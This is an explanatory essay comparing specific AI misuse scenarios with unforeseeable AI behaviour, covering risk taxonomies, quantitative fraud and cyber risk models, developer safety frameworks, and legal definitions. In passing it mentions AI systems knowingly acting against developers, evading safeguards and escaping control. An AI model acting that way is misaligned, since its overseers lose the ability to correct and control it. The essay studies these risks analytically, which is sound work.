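# Specific Misuse Scenarios or General Unpredictability: What to Worry About in Advanced AI

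## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause both harms that people can describe beforehand and harms that they can't. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which deserves more attention. Some study specific cases of misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to harm others, and ask what would prevent each one. Others expect very capable systems, or many systems interacting, to behave in ways that people can't predict, so that any list of cases leaves out the main danger.

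### A story about a cleaning robot

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) includes a short fictional interim report on an attack at a finance ministry. A cleaning robot called SweepBot, the same brand as the ministry's own robots, enters the underground car park late at night. It waits for two of the ministry's robots to come through on their regular patrol, follows them into a service lift and parks beside them in the utility room. On the day of the attack, it collects litter and sweeps corridors with the others. When its camera detects the finance minister, it stops cleaning and heads straight for the minister. A hidden bomb then explodes at close range, killing the minister and wounding staff nearby. Investigators trace the robot to an office supply store in Potsdam, but the buyer paid cash and they can trace it no further.

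The 26 authors said their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts", since some might not be technically possible within five years, or might be possible but never happen. The scenarios are also not exhaustive, because "other malicious uses will undoubtedly be invented that we do not currently foresee." Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, gave a similar warning about their own examples of malicious use, which they called "only those we can foresee". Both groups acknowledge that their lists have gaps, but they do not concede that this makes the lists a poor place to start.

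Brundage and colleagues also considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, and only cases in which somebody sets out to undermine another's security. They left out mass unemployment, competitors who cut corners on safety, and conflicts that run out of control because autonomous weapons act too fast, though they called such threats "real, important, and urgent". They also left out AI that outperforms people at every task, whose implications they found hard even to conceptualise. These exclusions cover much of what worries the other side.

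SweepBot is a misuse scenario, meaning a description of events in which a person uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose. A threat model is a structured account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what currently stops them. To turn the story into a threat model, an analyst would drop the minister and the shop in Potsdam and ask who can buy such a robot, fit it with explosives and make it recognise a face, and which of those steps is hard. The analyst would also ask whether anyone at the ministry counts the robots in the utility room, which a building manager could start doing immediately.

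### The case for worrying about the machines themselves

In August 2017, more than a hundred founders and heads of AI and robotics companies signed the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). They feared that despots and terrorists would use autonomous weapons against innocent people, and that hackers would take over such weapons. Taha Yasseri of the Oxford Internet Institute responded the same month in *Never mind killer robots* (2017), an essay also published by the World Economic Forum as *Forget about 'killer robots'*. He wrote that the real threat is much bigger and comes "not just from human misconduct but from the machines themselves".

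Yasseri's argument comes from the study of complex systems. The behavior of such a system is not a simple sum of the behavior of its parts, a small change can amplify itself, and nobody can measure the exact state of the whole at any moment. The system may therefore surprise its makers even when each part works as designed. Yasseri expects more surprises as machines become more numerous and more autonomous. He asks what would happen if a self-driving car "trained" in Germany met a crowd of Italian-trained cars at a junction, and answers that we do not know. He says that unpredictability grows exponentially with the number of machines, but gives no calculation.

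He does offer a study of Wikipedia that he co-authored. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted how often bots (programs that edit articles automatically) undid one another's edits in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. On the English edition, a bot undid other bots' edits an average of 105 times over the decade, compared with 3 times for human editors. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years.

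The evidence is weaker than the essay suggests. Bots edit far more than people do, and a smaller share of their edits are reversals. Yasseri writes that bots cooperate much better on German Wikipedia than on Portuguese Wikipedia, and that only differences between the human editors can explain this. In the study, the gap in reversals per bot between those two editions disappears once the researchers account for how much more the Portuguese bots edit. The researchers also believed that the conflict had already ended, because in 2013 Wikipedia changed how it stores links between languages.

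Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, then sorted the bots' reversals in seven language editions by purpose and found that nearly all were upkeep, such as removing links that had become redundant. By their most cautious count, at most 4% of the cases in which one bot reversed another on an article were real conflicts, and their better estimate was about 0.5%. A few were exactly what Yasseri describes. For example, FrescoBot tidied up a clumsy form of link, and Mathbot restored it at its next daily update. They did this to each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012. Nobody noticed for more than two years, and the two programmers had no disagreement about the links.

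So well-behaved programs can work against each other without anyone noticing. This rarely happened on Wikipedia, and the damage in this case was some untidy links. The example doesn't settle anything about machines more intelligent than people, which are the concern of Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Dafoe also co-wrote the SweepBot report, which is a reason not to think of researchers as split into two fixed camps. A year after that report, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) divided AI risks into three kinds in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, and most later writers use some form of that division. Analysts already discussed the first two, misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when the user means harm, as with a faked voice or video in a fraud. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody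 intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. The paper adds structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, so that even careful and well-meaning people come under pressure to take dangerous steps.

Their example is Europe's railways in 1914. On one reading, which historians still debate, the railways helped to bring on the First World War because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. AI could have a similar effect if it helped one state to track another's missile submarines. The second state might then fear losing its ability to strike back and be tempted to escalate early in a crisis.

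We can distinguish misuse, accidents and structural risks by asking whose behaviour would have to change to reduce the danger. For misuse it is the malicious person's, and for an accident it is the engineer's. A risk is structural if changing any one person's behaviour would barely affect it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

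The categories matter in practice because different people work on them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, separates deliberate attacks from unintended failures because it treats threat modelling and quality assurance as different disciplines. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts risks by what drives them. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly does what its developer did not want. Mistakes come from the complexity of the real world, and structural risks come from incentives and culture. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Under malicious use, it reports that criminals and state-linked groups now use AI tools in real cyber operations. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues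 knew of no publicly documented case of this.

Even the word "misuse" has different meanings in these works. Brundage and colleagues (2018) require only an intent to compromise the security of a person, a group or a society. The later DeepMind definition also requires the user to act against the developer's intent. A government that builds its own system to hunt dissidents is therefore a malicious user under the first definition but, on a literal reading, not a misuser under the second.

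The categories overlap in the cases they cover as well as in their wording. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the deliberate release of an uncontrolled AI agent as malicious use. A person with bad intentions releases the agent, but how much harm follows depends on what it does once nobody controls it, which is a question for people who study accidents or misalignment.

Accidents can have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. By early 2019, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, investigators had found that the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking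 of cutting their unit. It is also debatable whether this should be called an accident. In a forum debate titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), one reader suggested that negligent but unintended harm sits between accident and misuse. Another participant, Rohin Shah, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

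Structural risks also overlap with misuse. AI makes personal data cheaper to collect and trade, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe count the resulting loss of privacy as a structural effect. In another of the 2018 stories, a man named Avinash rants online about corruption and orders smoke bombs for a speech in a park. The next day a police officer comes for him at work because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. That system would rely on the same cheap data, yet the story appears in a catalogue of malicious uses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which sorts risks into three categories of its own, acknowledges that many real risks combine several causes or fit no category.

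More importantly, misuse, accident and structure sort harms by cause, while the dispute between Yasseri and the writers of scenarios is partly about cause and partly about foresight. A harm's cause does not determine whether anyone foresaw it. A criminal may invent an attack that is on nobody's list, while a self-driving car misreading a junction is an accident that engineers have foreseen for years. Someone who says "the real danger is what we cannot predict" may therefore be talking about new crimes as much as about machines that behave unexpectedly.

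### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

"Unpredictable" needs the same care because it covers three different states of knowledge. The economist Frank Knight separated two of them in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. According to Econlib's *Frank Hyneman Knight*, the difference matters in insurance because people can insure against an outcome when somebody can work out its probability.

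When a couple buys a house, a burst pipe is a risk, because an insurer with records of many thousands of houses can say how often pipes burst and set a price. The council may also build a main road behind the garden one day. The couple can name this possibility and worry about it, but they have no record from which to draw a probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Unawareness is when a possibility doesn't occur to the couple at all, as when neither of them has ever heard of radon, a radioactive gas that can seep into a cellar from the ground.

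Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical study of this last condition, give an exact test. A person is aware of a possibility if they could factor it into the decision as things stand, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Mere forgetfulness therefore counts as unawareness, and so does lacking the very concept, as early industrialists lacked that of a global greenhouse effect. The philosophers' running example is a conservationist who must decide whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She sees two possibilities: the moth eats the cactus or it does not. She has missed a third, that the moth eats native plants and becomes a pest itself. (In Australia in the 1920s the moth did clear the cactus. Some other imported pest controls there ended badly.)

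The house buyers could have asked a surveyor about radon, but the industrialists had nobody to ask. With AI, it matters a good deal whether we have someone to ask about the risks.

Yasseri's essay covers all three states without saying where it moves from one to the next. His first example, the weather, is mostly risk in Knight's sense. Nobody can forecast it far ahead, but everyone knows what kinds of weather there are, and old records show how often each occurs, so farmers insure against it. The cars at the Italian junction are closer to Knightian uncertainty, because we can picture a crash but have no record of such traffic from which to estimate how often one would happen. He reaches unawareness only when he writes that the behaviour of a large system of sophisticated robots "could go beyond our imagination".

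SweepBot is the same kind of case as the road behind the garden. There is no series of robot assassinations from which to compute a rate, and Brundage and colleagues did not offer one. They described a possibility that a ministry's security staff may never have considered. A scenario can make people aware of a possibility in this way without making its probability any clearer.

### Three disputes in one

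People who argue over scenarios and unpredictability are usually arguing about three things together, and it helps to pull them apart.

One question is which worry is better founded. For a misuse scenario, that depends on whether each step is feasible, whether anybody would want to carry it out, and how likely the whole chain is. For unpredictability, the hard part is showing that surprising behaviour would cause harm. The German car at the Italian junction might cause a pile-up, or it might just wait too long and annoy the drivers behind. Unpredictability is a reason to expect damage only if damaging outcomes make up a good share of what the system might do, and somebody has to argue that they do.

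Another question is which worry guides action better, since a worry can be well founded and still be of little practical use. Hardly anyone would deny that AI will have effects nobody has thought of, but that gives a guard at the ministry door little to act on. The SweepBot story is almost certainly wrong in its details, yet it suggests checking the robots in the utility room against an inventory, which would also turn up a robot that carried a microphone instead of a bomb. But a ministry that guarded only against cleaning robots would have learned the wrong lesson from the story.

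Another question is whether work on one worry takes effort away from the other. Sometimes it clearly does. The DeepMind strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment and gives structural risks less room, partly because each structural risk often needs its own approach. According to the strategy, though, much of the same technical work should also help with structural risks, and to that extent the effort is shared. How far the two worries compete depends on the particular measure and on who is funding it. A researcher could believe that unforeseen behaviour is the greater danger and still spend the coming year on misuse scenarios, because those are the problems she knows how to make progress on.

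## How misuse scenarios are built and used in AI risk assessment

People who work on misuse scenarios want to turn a story into something a company or government can act on. Most follow similar steps, borrowed from cybersecurity and nuclear plant safety engineering. Ordinary fraud is a better example of these steps than SweepBot because there is far more evidence about fraud.

### From a story to a safeguard

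Suppose a criminal posing as a supplier writes to a firm's accounts clerk and asks the clerk to send the next payment to a new bank account. This is a form of business email compromise.

An analyst first names the harm, which here is money stolen from firms, and then the actor. The rest of the analysis depends on the actor, because a small criminal group with little technical skill faces different obstacles from an intelligence service. The analyst then lists the steps in order. The group has to pick a firm, find out who its suppliers are and which clerk pays its bills, write a message the clerk will believe, answer any questions, and move the money before the bank can recall it.

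The next step is to find what currently stops the group. Anybody can send identical emails in bulk, but most clerks will ignore them. A message that names the right supplier and imitates its style is more convincing, but somebody has to research and write each one, possibly in a foreign language. The obstacle is the need for skilled labour, which an AI system would remove if it could study each target and write a personal message cheaply.

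The analyst now needs a test for that ability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes one from 2024. An automated system gathered public information about its targets and wrote to them, and 54% clicked on the link. Human experts did about as well, while the click rate for traditional phishing messages (deceptive emails that try to get a click or a password) was 12%. The experiment measured clicks rather than payments, so it tests only one of the steps, but it suggests that AI had already removed much of the difficulty of that step.

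A test result matters more if someone has decided beforehand how to respond to it. A capability threshold is a level of measured AI ability at which a developer has committed to add safeguards or stop. Meta's safety framework covers nearly the whole chain for fraud. The outcome is widespread economic damage from long-running scams. In the threat scenario, an AI system runs such a scam from the first friendly message to moving the money, for much less than criminals now charge one another for the same services. The enabling ability is planning and carrying out long tasks alone, using websites and software.

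Most other developers start from a model's abilities and describe the misuse scenario in less detail. Some of their thresholds are hard to apply because they depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". The developer Magic is more exact, and sets one of its thresholds at a tenfold drop in the cost to an expert attacker of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not say why.

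The last step is to identify safeguards. The developer could train its model to refuse such requests, watch for users who pose as a supplier to hundreds of firms, or restrict the most useful tools to customers it has checked. The firm could tell its clerk to phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before changing any bank details. The call costs almost nothing, and the analyst would think of it just by writing down the steps and noticing that the fraud cannot work unless the bank details are changed.

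Working in this order also makes it easier to find out that a worry is wrong. If AI-written messages fooled nobody, or if banks could always recall the money, the analyst would know which step had failed and could move on.

### Choosing which scenarios to model

There are too many possible misuses to study each one like this. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a method for choosing which to study, developed mainly at the research organisation SaferAI. They sort attacks by actor, target and type, using a RAND Corporation scale for actors that runs from amateur hackers to the most capable states. Combining these categories gives 560 possible scenarios, most of which they discard.

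*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the companion study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), uses nine scenarios. The researchers favoured attacks that were already common. They removed unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking a power grid, along with near-duplicates and attacks in which they expected AI to make little difference. The remaining scenarios range from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Ransomware and infrastructure sabotage each appear twice, once with a small victim and once with a large one, so the researchers can see whether AI helps attackers move up to larger victims.

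Murray and colleagues acknowledge that choosing scenarios from history favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. They think this is acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months, because wholly new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over so short a time.

The events of 2025 only partly support them. Jackson and colleagues recount that early that year, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. By November, Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group left 80–90% of the tactical work to AI. The steps were familiar, such as finding weak points, moving through a network and copying data out, but in less than a year the share of the work that people had to do had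 fallen. A list based on past attacks would have had most of the steps right but could still have badly underestimated how many attacks a small group can run.

### Putting numbers on a scenario

To estimate the size of a risk, Murray and colleagues multiply four quantities:

expected yearly loss = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × loss per success

The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances of its separate steps. In the invoice fraud example, suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 groups each make 5 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. On average, one of the 50 attempts succeeds, so the expected annual loss is $1 million. If AI lets each group make 20 attempts a year and raises the success rate to 4%, an average of 8 out of 200 attempts succeed, and the expected annual loss rises to $8 million.

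| Case (invented numbers) | Actors | Attempts per actor | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 5 | 2% | $1 million | $1 million |
| With AI | 10 | 20 | 4% | $1 million | $8 million |
| With AI, attempts held at 5 | 10 | 5 | 4% | $1 million | $2 million |
| With AI, success held at 2% | 10 | 20 | 2% | $1 million | $4 million |

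The last two rows are the useful ones for choosing a safeguard. Account monitoring that kept the groups to 5 attempts each would reduce the loss to $2 million, while better training for clerks that kept the success rate at 2% would reduce it to only $4 million. The researchers call an increase in the number of attempts volume uplift and an increase in the success rate efficacy uplift. Here a fourfold increase in volume and a twofold increase in efficacy produce the eightfold rise in losses. On a logarithmic scale, which turns the multiplication into addition, volume accounts for two thirds of the rise and efficacy for one third. Murray and colleagues use this calculation to see which factor matters most in each of their nine scenarios, and they find that no single factor dominates in all of them.

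The result is only as accurate as the inputs. If the true success rate with AI could be from 1% to 10%, the expected loss could be from $2 million to $20 million. If easier fraud also drew in five more groups, the $8 million estimate would rise to $12 million. Murray and colleagues therefore ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how sure the expert is that the true value lies between those two. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times to produce a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

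The researchers can use crime statistics and case studies to estimate the baseline risk without AI, and they had experts check the figures. In one trial, they secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities that an expert was reviewing, and he objected to all three. The trial had only one reviewer and one set of numbers, but it suggests that a specialist can spot an implausible baseline.

The figures for attackers with AI are much less reliable. Experts looked at tasks from two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, and judged how well an attacker would do with an AI that could solve everything up to a given task. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part. They covered one scenario, ransomware against small firms, which alone required 50 sets of estimates from each of them. For the other scenarios, the researchers had an AI model play five imaginary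 experts. Where they could compare the two, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In some comparisons, the humans' estimate of the overall increase in risk was more than ten times as large as the AI's.

With AI at the level of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur email fraud rose the most. An increase in fraud is believable because the click-rate experiment also supports it, but the estimated size is not, because it is based on how well an AI solves hacking puzzles and neither set of tests measures persuasion. In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI seemed to reduce the expected loss. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers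 and gave narrower ranges than the baseline. The narrower ranges excluded the rare, very expensive attacks, which lowered the average.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They hope instead to make disagreements more precise. Two people who both think that AI will "significantly" increase fraud may not realise that one expects twice as many attempts and the other a hundred times as many. Once they write the numbers down, they can see what they would need to find out.

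### Working back from a threshold

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the model makes some intolerable outcome too likely, and may not need a figure in dollars. Jackson and colleagues propose to answer this question with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. Murray and colleagues also store their scenarios in such networks, but each network covers one type of attack. Jackson and colleagues want a network that covers everything relevant to a threshold, including how good the defences are and how easily criminals can get hold of the model.

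This method is attractive because new evidence changes the estimate by a fixed rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that analysts estimate a 20% chance that a new model can correspond convincingly with a clerk. If it can, they put the chance that fraud will cross the intolerable line at 50%, and if it can't, at 5%. The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%. The model then passes a test that models with this ability pass 90% of the time and models without it pass 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has the ability rises from 20% to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.16), about 53%, and the chance of crossing the line rises to about 29%. The analysts don't have to rewrite the scenario, and anyone who objects to the 29% can point to the input they dispute.

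A real network would have many more points, and filling them in is difficult. One point Jackson and colleagues suggest is the increase in phishing caused by AI. An industry group counted 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025, but that count does not show how much of the rise came from AI. Security companies, which supply much of the data, may also exaggerate threats that their products address. The work also grows quickly with the number of connections. If one yes-or-no fact depends on ten others, somebody has to supply 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of those ten. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

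Even a perfect network would not determine how much risk is acceptable. As the researchers say, whether a 29% chance is tolerable is a question for society, and most of the people at risk from fraud do not decide whether to release the model.

### Starting from the system instead of the story

Both methods need somebody to think of fraud first. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to avoid relying on the dangers that people already talk about by starting from aspects of the AI system. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) summarise the procedure in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Assessors go through four groups of aspects: the system's abilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of life it can affect. They ask what harm each aspect could lead to, alone or with others, and what harm could follow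 if the system is bad at something. They trace paths forwards from the system and backwards from possible harms.

An AI assistant might have the ability to write letters, knowledge of how firms pay their bills and access to a company's email. An assessor who went through those aspects would probably arrive at the invoice fraud, and might also notice that the assistant could misread an ordinary message and send a payment to the wrong account. An analyst who began with a fraudster would have no reason to look for that error, because it involves no criminal.

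This method produces a very long list, and Murray and colleagues describe the results as systematic but potentially overwhelming. Wisakanto and colleagues keep the work manageable partly by placing likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, instead of asking for exact probabilities. Their method is better suited to finding risks, and the four-factor calculation to comparing safeguards against a known risk, so an assessor could sensibly use one after the other. But people wrote the list of aspects, so it will omit any ability that nobody has recognised.

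### How much a set of scenarios covers

The nine cyber scenarios cover a small but unknown fraction of what criminals could do. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on total risk. They also find no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is large enough, even in cybersecurity, where people have been classifying attacks for decades.

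A standard way to allow for what a model leaves out is to add a "leak" term, a small probability that the attack succeeds by a route nobody has described. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. In the invoice example without AI, suppose that an unlisted route gives each attempt an extra, independent 1% chance of success. The total chance of success is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or 2.98%, and the expected loss rises from $1 million to $1.49 million. The 1% would have to be estimated from something other than evidence about the listed routes.

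Adding detail doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. An expert who has seen many break-ins may judge quite well how often a skilled group gets into a company's network, because that estimate implicitly covers every way in. If the analyst asks only about particular ways in, the estimate leaves out any others. The analyst must also decide how each added factor relates to the rest. Five factors form 10 pairs and ten factors form 45, and most risk models treat them as independent. That assumption may be wrong because, as the workshop paper notes, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

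Many experts at the workshop doubted that the available data could support very detailed models. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several simpler ones and comparing them. Two models might give very different estimates of the yearly loss from fraud but both predict that monitoring accounts helps more than training clerks, which is enough for many decisions.

These models are hard to check against real events. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that concern AI researchers have not happened. Researchers can still test parts of a model. For example, they can give novices an AI system, measure how much it improves their performance at one step of an attack, and compare the result with what the experts had guessed.

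### What developers commit to

The evidence suggests that AI companies have done little to build misuse scenarios or to search for surprises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria. On risk modelling, which includes describing how a harm would come about, Meta scored 41%, xAI scored 31%, and the other ten scored between 4% and 29%. xAI had published the most concrete example, five steps by which somebody might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. No developer had published probabilities or severity scores for its risk models.

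All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on looking for risks that were not already on their lists. Amazon and G42 mentioned that testers who deliberately attack a model might come across new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for emerging ones. None committed to a process for finding them.

These grades have limits. The evaluators took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop it. They graded only what companies promised in their frameworks, so they could not credit Anthropic for the open-ended testing of its models that it had described in 2022 but left out of its framework. They graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The evaluators also come from SaferAI, which promotes risk modelling and helped G42 write its framework, so they have some interest in what counts as good practice.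 None of this easily explains why every company scored so low on unlisted risks, since a written commitment to look for them would have raised the score.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of the wider field, similarly concludes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. It adds that the methods for doing so are immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Most of these companies had committed to so little scenario work that it is hard to blame that work for crowding out the search for unknown dangers.

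Requiring scenarios can still lead companies to exclude vaguer risks. Cohere, one of the 12, excluded risks from AI systems that act or copy themselves on their own, saying that research on them often lacked clear threat models. A company following that rule would pay least attention to the dangers that people understand least. Whether Cohere was right depends on how likely those dangers are, and the lack of a good scenario is only weak evidence that they are unlikely.

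### Two legal approaches

Lawmakers face the same choice between naming dangers and requiring developers to look for them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly by size. Jackson and colleagues summarise this threshold in the workshop paper as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The AI model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

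The invoice fraud shows what such a definition leaves out. The Act counts damage from a single incident, so a thousand separate frauds of $1 million each would not qualify, even though they add up to $1 billion. A fraud in which a criminal closely directed the AI would not qualify either. These limits may be reasonable in a law about catastrophes, and a closed list lets developers tell what the law covers. But the definition would exclude a new kind of disaster that fits none of the listed cases, however many people it killed.

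The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four listed risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks that their own models might create. They have to develop scenarios for every risk they identify, including entirely new ones, which is a sensible way to combine an open-ended search for risks with the analysis of specific scenarios.

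It is less clear how hard a developer must look. The Code requires "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term, and Jackson and colleagues found in 2026 that experts did not agree on its meaning. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't settled what counts as a violation. The fine also gives a company no reason to search for unlisted risks if it never promised to do so.

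### Whether anyone can bound the failures of a general-purpose system

The methods in this section descend from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which American engineers broke a nuclear accident down into smaller failures and estimated how likely each was. Critics of scenario work can fairly object that a reactor is a poor model for AI. Engineers know a reactor's parts and what each is for, so they can list most of the ways it might fail. A general-purpose AI system does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and people use it for purposes its makers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that it may also fail in ways nobody anticipated. The workshop paper accepts this objection and calls the assumption behind the older methods a poor fit for AI unless researchers adapt those methods heavily.

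The objection is correct about one use of scenarios, which is adding up their losses to prove that an AI system is safe enough. However many scenarios a developer includes, the unlisted cases might be worse than all the listed ones together, and estimating the listed losses more carefully would not fix this.

But a lower bound is enough to show that a system is too dangerous. If a society will tolerate $5 million a year in AI-assisted fraud and one well-supported scenario is already estimated to cause $8 million, the unlisted scenarios can only add to the total. The developer has a reason to act before the list is complete. An incomplete list also still allows safeguards to be compared. Account monitoring would cut the loss from invoice fraud by more than clerk training would, whatever else the model might do.

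Misuse is also easier to bound than the AI system itself, because a criminal has to take practical steps in the world. There may be no limit to the messages an AI could write to an accounts clerk, but the thief still needs a payment to move from the firm's account to another. Someone making a weapon still needs materials. By working backwards from the harm, an analyst can often find a few steps that very different plans would share, and guard those without predicting what the AI will write.

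This reply is weaker when no person is in charge. If an AI system pursues its own aim, the analyst may not know which harm to work back from. There is also no record of past cases to use as a baseline, and Jackson and colleagues single out loss of control as an area where it is especially hard to list every scenario. Researchers can still write scenarios about it and test for particular abilities, such as evading a safeguard, but they have much less reason to think they have found the steps every such failure would have to go through.

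## How detail distorts judgments of probability

Risk models for AI depend on people's judgments of probability. Psychologists have found that a detailed story can seem more likely than it is, and that people tend to give too little weight to possibilities that nobody spells out. Someone comparing particular misuses of AI with effects that nobody can name could therefore overestimate the risk of the misuses and underestimate the risk of the other effects.

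### The conjunction rule

Under the conjunction rule, two things together can never be more probable than either one alone: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). For example, a firm can't be more likely to receive a fake invoice and pay it than to receive one, because every firm that pays a fake invoice has received it.

A story's probability falls quickly as the story gets longer. Suppose an invoice fraud has five steps, and each has a 60% chance of working if all the earlier ones worked. The whole fraud then has about an 8% chance of working (0.6⁵), even though each step is more likely to work than to fail. For the fraud to have an even chance of success, each step would need about an 87% chance of working.

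People easily forget the condition "given that all the earlier ones worked", which can make their estimate far too low. Suppose that 60% of criminal groups can write a convincing message, and that the same 60% can answer the clerk's questions. Both steps then succeed 60% of the time, but multiplying 60% by 60% would give 36%. A sceptic can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps and treating each as independent of the others.

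### A diplomatic break, with and without an invasion

People often break the conjunction rule without noticing. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second outcome requires the first, so it can't be more probable, but its average estimate was more than three times as high.

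The researchers found smaller differences in answers to a question about oil and to one they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia. The averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.

| Event in 1983 | Estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
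| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the way people think about causes. People naturally ask how likely a diplomatic break would be if the Soviet Union invaded Poland, and the answer is fairly high. They then adjust that figure too little for the chance that there is no invasion.

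Different people judged the two versions, so no forecaster contradicted himself, and it is hard to say which group was further from the truth. Perhaps the analysts who read only about the break had not thought of Poland, and their 0.14% may have been too low. Tversky and Kahneman allow for this when they say that people tend to overestimate events that are easy to imagine, underestimate other events, or both. Someone who learns about the conjunction fallacy may therefore be wrong to lower the probability of every detailed scenario, because the error may instead be that their estimate for the broader event is too low.

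People make a similar mistake when they put a price on a risk. Hogarth (2002), in *Insurance and safety after September 11, 2001*, describes an experiment in which people offered more for air-travel insurance against "terrorist acts" than for insurance that would pay out whatever the cause. The broader policy pays in every case that the narrower one does, and in others too. The purchases were hypothetical, and a price isn't quite a probability because people may also pay to feel less afraid, but fear doesn't make the narrower policy a better buy. Hogarth's explanation is that people see an event as riskier when they can easily imagine it, and the word "terrorist" makes the event easier to imagine.

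### The dispute over how people read the questions

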